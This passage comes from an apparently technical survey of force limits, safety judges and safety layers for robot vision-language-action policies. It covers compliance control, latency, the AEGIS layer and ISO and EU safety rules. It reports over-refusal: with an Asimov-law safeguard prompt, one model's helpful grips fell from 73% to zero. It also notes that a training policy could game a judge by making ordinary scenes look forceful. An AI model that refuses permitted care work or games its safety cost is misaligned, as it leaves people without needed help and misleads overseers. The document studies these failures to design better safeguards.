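where K is the stiffness and d is the distance between the two positions. *CompVLA* (2026) points out that if the target lies exactly at the point of contact, d is zero and no stiffness will produce any pressure. Its policy therefore learns a displacement as well as a stiffness. With a stiffness of 500 N/m, a target 2 cm behind the board gives 10 N. A cost that starts at 20 N would leave room for wiping, but one that charged every contact would teach the robot to wipe the air.

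Hammering is a harder case, because a blow that drives a nail would badly injure a hand. A wrist sensor measures a large force either way, so it can't distinguish the two, and it detects the blow too late to prevent it. The robot needs to identify the target before the swing, and a separate sensor should confirm that nobody is within reach.

Helping a person stand up requires sustained force on their body. Supporting a fifth of a 70 kg person's weight takes about 137 N, which may approach the contact limits described earlier. Releasing the person halfway up could be worse than continuing.

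*On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (Xie, Rice and Correll, 2025) studies whether a safeguard can separate helpful from harmful force. The researchers gave vision-language models a picture and asked for a plan of forces and torques. Some requests were helpful (set a dislocated wrist, massage a neck, make a surgical incision) and others were harmful (break a wrist, strangle a neck, stab a man).

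The safeguard was Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, added to the prompt with an instruction to give no valid plan if the model believed it might break the law. The law forbids a robot to injure a person or, through inaction, allow a person to come to harm. The first test used 1,800 queries across three models, five prompts and six tasks, with and without the safeguard. A plan counted as harmful or helpful if its force exceeded a fixed threshold. In a second test of 360 queries, the models set a grip force instead.

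| Response | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful force plan | 53% | 19% |
| Helpful force plan | 50% | about 38% |
| Harmful grip | 67% | 1.7% |
| Helpful grip | 91% | 45% |

The safeguard distinguished between harmful and helpful requests, removing nearly two thirds of the harmful force plans and about a quarter of the helpful ones. But it also removed half of the helpful grips. This loss varied greatly by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of helpful grips fell from 73% to zero, while GPT-4.1 Mini's stayed at 100%.

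No robot carried out these plans, and a large force in response to a helpful request was not necessarily useful. All three models are old as of late 2026, and Xie and colleagues deliberately tested only one simple safeguard. The study shows how a broad veto can block useful contact, but its percentages are therefore weak evidence of how a current judge with a carefully written prompt would perform.

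Xie and colleagues use night-time care for elderly people to explain why refusals matter. A robot that never presses on a person can't adjust someone's position in bed. Asimov's law applies here too, because it also forbids allowing harm through inaction. A cost function that penalizes only contact omits that kind of harm.

### Whether a judge may loosen a force limit

One cautious answer is to let the judge only tighten the limit:

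effective limit = min(fixed limit, judge's limit).

A mistaken judge can then make the robot too gentle, but it can't push the force above the fixed limit. However, that limit has to be high enough for the task that needs the most force. If a stuck drawer needs 60 N, the limit must be at least 60 N, and a glass with a limit of 20 N is safe only if the judge recognises it as glass. A fixed limit of 20 N would protect the glass but leave the drawer shut.

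*CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model more freedom but corrects its output using measured force. About once a second, a vision-language model proposes the arm's stiffness from camera images, the instruction and force readings. A controller running 1,000 times a second then multiplies that stiffness by a factor between 0.2 and 1, which falls when the measured force is too high. If the model proposes 800 N/m and the target is 5 cm inside an obstacle, the spring force would be 40 N at a factor of 1 and 8 N at a factor of 0.2.

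The model can therefore make the arm stiffer for pushing a heavy box than for wiping a board, but it can't cancel the reduction. On a real arm, the stiffness ranged from 800 to 1,000 for a 3 kg box and from 400 to 600 for a whiteboard. In simulated tasks with a 30 N limit, the average success rate rose from 9.86% to 17.29%. A run failed after three consecutive readings above the limit, so the low rates partly reflect a strict test. Zhang, Huang and colleagues didn't test the model's choices separately from the force correction, so some of the improvement may come from the controller alone.

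Permission can also depend on the object rather than the amount of force. In the simulated grasping and wiping tasks from Tabbara and colleagues, an instruction such as "avoid the wine bottle" forbids contact with one or two objects, and the robot may collide with the rest. This is useful if the remaining objects are sturdy, but on the desk, permission to touch a glass should not imply permission to hit it hard.

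A model can also adjust how strongly force readings influence the policy's actions. *FR-VLA* (2026) does this with a signal based on the images and instruction, and it had the highest average success in tests on five real contact tasks. Such a signal should not also control the safety limit, because the model could wrongly treat force as irrelevant during a collision. The policy may then ignore the reading, but the controller should still respond to it.

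A workable compromise is for the designer to list modes in advance, each with its own force ceiling. The judge can loosen a limit by choosing a different mode, such as wiping or opening a drawer, but it can't raise a mode's ceiling. A mode with dangerous forces, such as hammering, would also require a sensor to confirm that no people are nearby.

The restriction also matters in training. If a judge can raise the force limit, a policy can lower its cost by making an ordinary scene look like a forceful task. A simulator can prevent this by supplying the object's identity and the current task directly.

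### Slow judges and fast impacts

A correct verdict is of little use after the impact. Li and colleagues note that delay can make even a correct safety intervention ineffective. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second covers these distances while different components compute an answer:

| Component | Computing time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Language model writes constraints in E²-CARE | 1.96 s | 98 cm |
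| Fast vision-language monitor for driving | about 0.5 s | 25 cm |
| VLSA's safety layer | 0.356 ms | 0.2 mm |
| E²-CARE's control filter | 0.15 ms | 0.1 mm |

*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) describes the driving monitor, which runs once or twice a second beside the car's main controller and triggers a fail-safe response when it detects a hazard. Compressing the model and speeding up its attention calculations made it about 50 times faster. But another compression format reduced its recall, the share of hazards it found, to 10.6%, so a judge's accuracy needs to be tested again after it is made faster.

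The judge can still help by slowing the arm in advance. Suppose the nearest obstacle is 20 cm away, the judge takes half a second and the arm brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The arm can stop in time if

0.5v + v²/4 ≤ 0.2,

which gives a speed v of at most 0.34 metres per second. If the judge also looks only once a second, the delay could reach 1.5 seconds and the permitted speed falls to about 0.13.

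*VLSA* divides the work by letting a model choose what to avoid and a geometric layer enforce the choice. Its system, AEGIS, works as follows:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the most critical obstacle, such as a red milk carton.
2. An object detector finds the carton in the image, and depth cameras locate it in space.
3. The software encloses the carton and the gripper in separate ellipsoids.
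4. At each control step, the safety layer makes the smallest change to the policy's action that keeps the ellipsoids apart.

The layer limits the approach speed to ten times the remaining distance per second. The gripper may therefore approach at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 5 cm away, and up to 0.1 metres per second at 1 cm.

The developers tested the system on 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path:

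| Permitted movement | Policy | Runs without a collision | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | π0.5 | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| Position only | π0.5 with AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| Position and rotation | π0.5 | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| Position and rotation | π0.5 with AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% |

Avoiding obstacles usually helped the task too, because a fallen object could block the target. On the longest tasks with rotation, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. *VLSA* explains that a detour can take the arm to positions the policy rarely encountered in training, where it may behave erratically.

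The mathematical guarantee covers only the gripper and the obstacle that the model identified, and it holds only if both ellipsoids are accurate. Most of the remaining collisions came from errors in identifying, locating or outlining the obstacle, which can leave a fast layer perfectly enforcing the wrong constraint. Others involved parts of the arm that the layer didn't protect. The layer also measures distance, not force, so the robot still needs a force limit for planned contact.

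### What safety standards require

Industrial standards set reliability requirements for the functions that protect people. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, a guide from a machine-safety company, lists the default requirements in ISO 10218-2:2025. A protective stop, which ends hazardous movement when a protective device triggers it, is mandatory and needs performance level d or safety integrity level 2. An emergency stop needs performance level c or safety integrity level 1. Performance levels run from a to e, with e the strictest. A designer may depart from the defaults after a more comprehensive risk assessment.

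One way to meet the higher requirement is a safety function with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, according to *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview from the automation company KEBA. That rate is about one failure in 258 years of continuous operation. It measures failures of the safety function, so it is not directly comparable with a judge's error rate. Still, it would be very hard to justify a protective stop that depended on a judge that misses 20% of harms. A force limit in a certified controller is a much more realistic candidate, and the judge can request extra stops.

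The first part of the standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), has the same household exclusion and also excludes healthcare robots, so it isn't enough on its own for a care robot.

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, the control system of autonomous mobile machinery must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor gives orders. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position and state. Remote-controlled mobile machinery must stop automatically if it detects a fault in a safety-related part. These rules don't mention model judges, but they suggest a sensible design for one that runs on a distant server, in which the judge may request a stop and the robot's own controller keeps people safe if the connection fails.

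Safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning must undergo third-party assessment, according to a European Parliament summary. A judge that keeps learning while it performs a safety function could fall into this category, but it is less clear whether one with fixed weights does.

### Authority in training and operation

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends strict filters while the robot runs and softer penalties while it learns. For the four desk conflicts, that division might look like this:

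| Conflict | Training | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Water over laptop | Charge the judge's calibrated cost to the semantic budget | A geometric layer keeps the glass away from the space above the laptop |
| Hidden hard grip | Charge the measured excess force | The gripper controller reduces the force |
| Harmless touch | Don't charge, but save the clip for recalibration | Continue within the force limit |
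| Dead force sensor | Exclude the episode from the physical cost | Bring the arm to a safe stop and repair the sensor |

During training, there is time to wait for a slow judge, and the code can add the probability of harm multiplied by the cost of that harm instead of requiring a yes-or-no verdict. With the earlier rates, an alarm raised only by the judge would add about $0.02 for an impact on a $5 glass and about $75 for water over a $1,000 laptop. During operation, however, the controller has to choose an action immediately.

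The two roles may also need different judges. In the tests by Farooq and colleagues, Qwen was the most accurate classifier and gave the most reliable confidence estimates, so it might be the better choice for labelling recorded episodes. InternVL might be better for slowing a robot before a hazard because it warned earlier, if its false alarms are tolerable.

Excluding episodes with a dead sensor matters because recording their cost as zero can hide a budget violation. Suppose a policy's true average physical cost is 3.3, the budget is 3, and the sensor is dead in one episode out of ten. If the code records a zero for those episodes, the measured average falls to 2.97. The multiplier then starts to fall, so training puts less pressure on the policy to reduce its physical cost even though it is still over budget.
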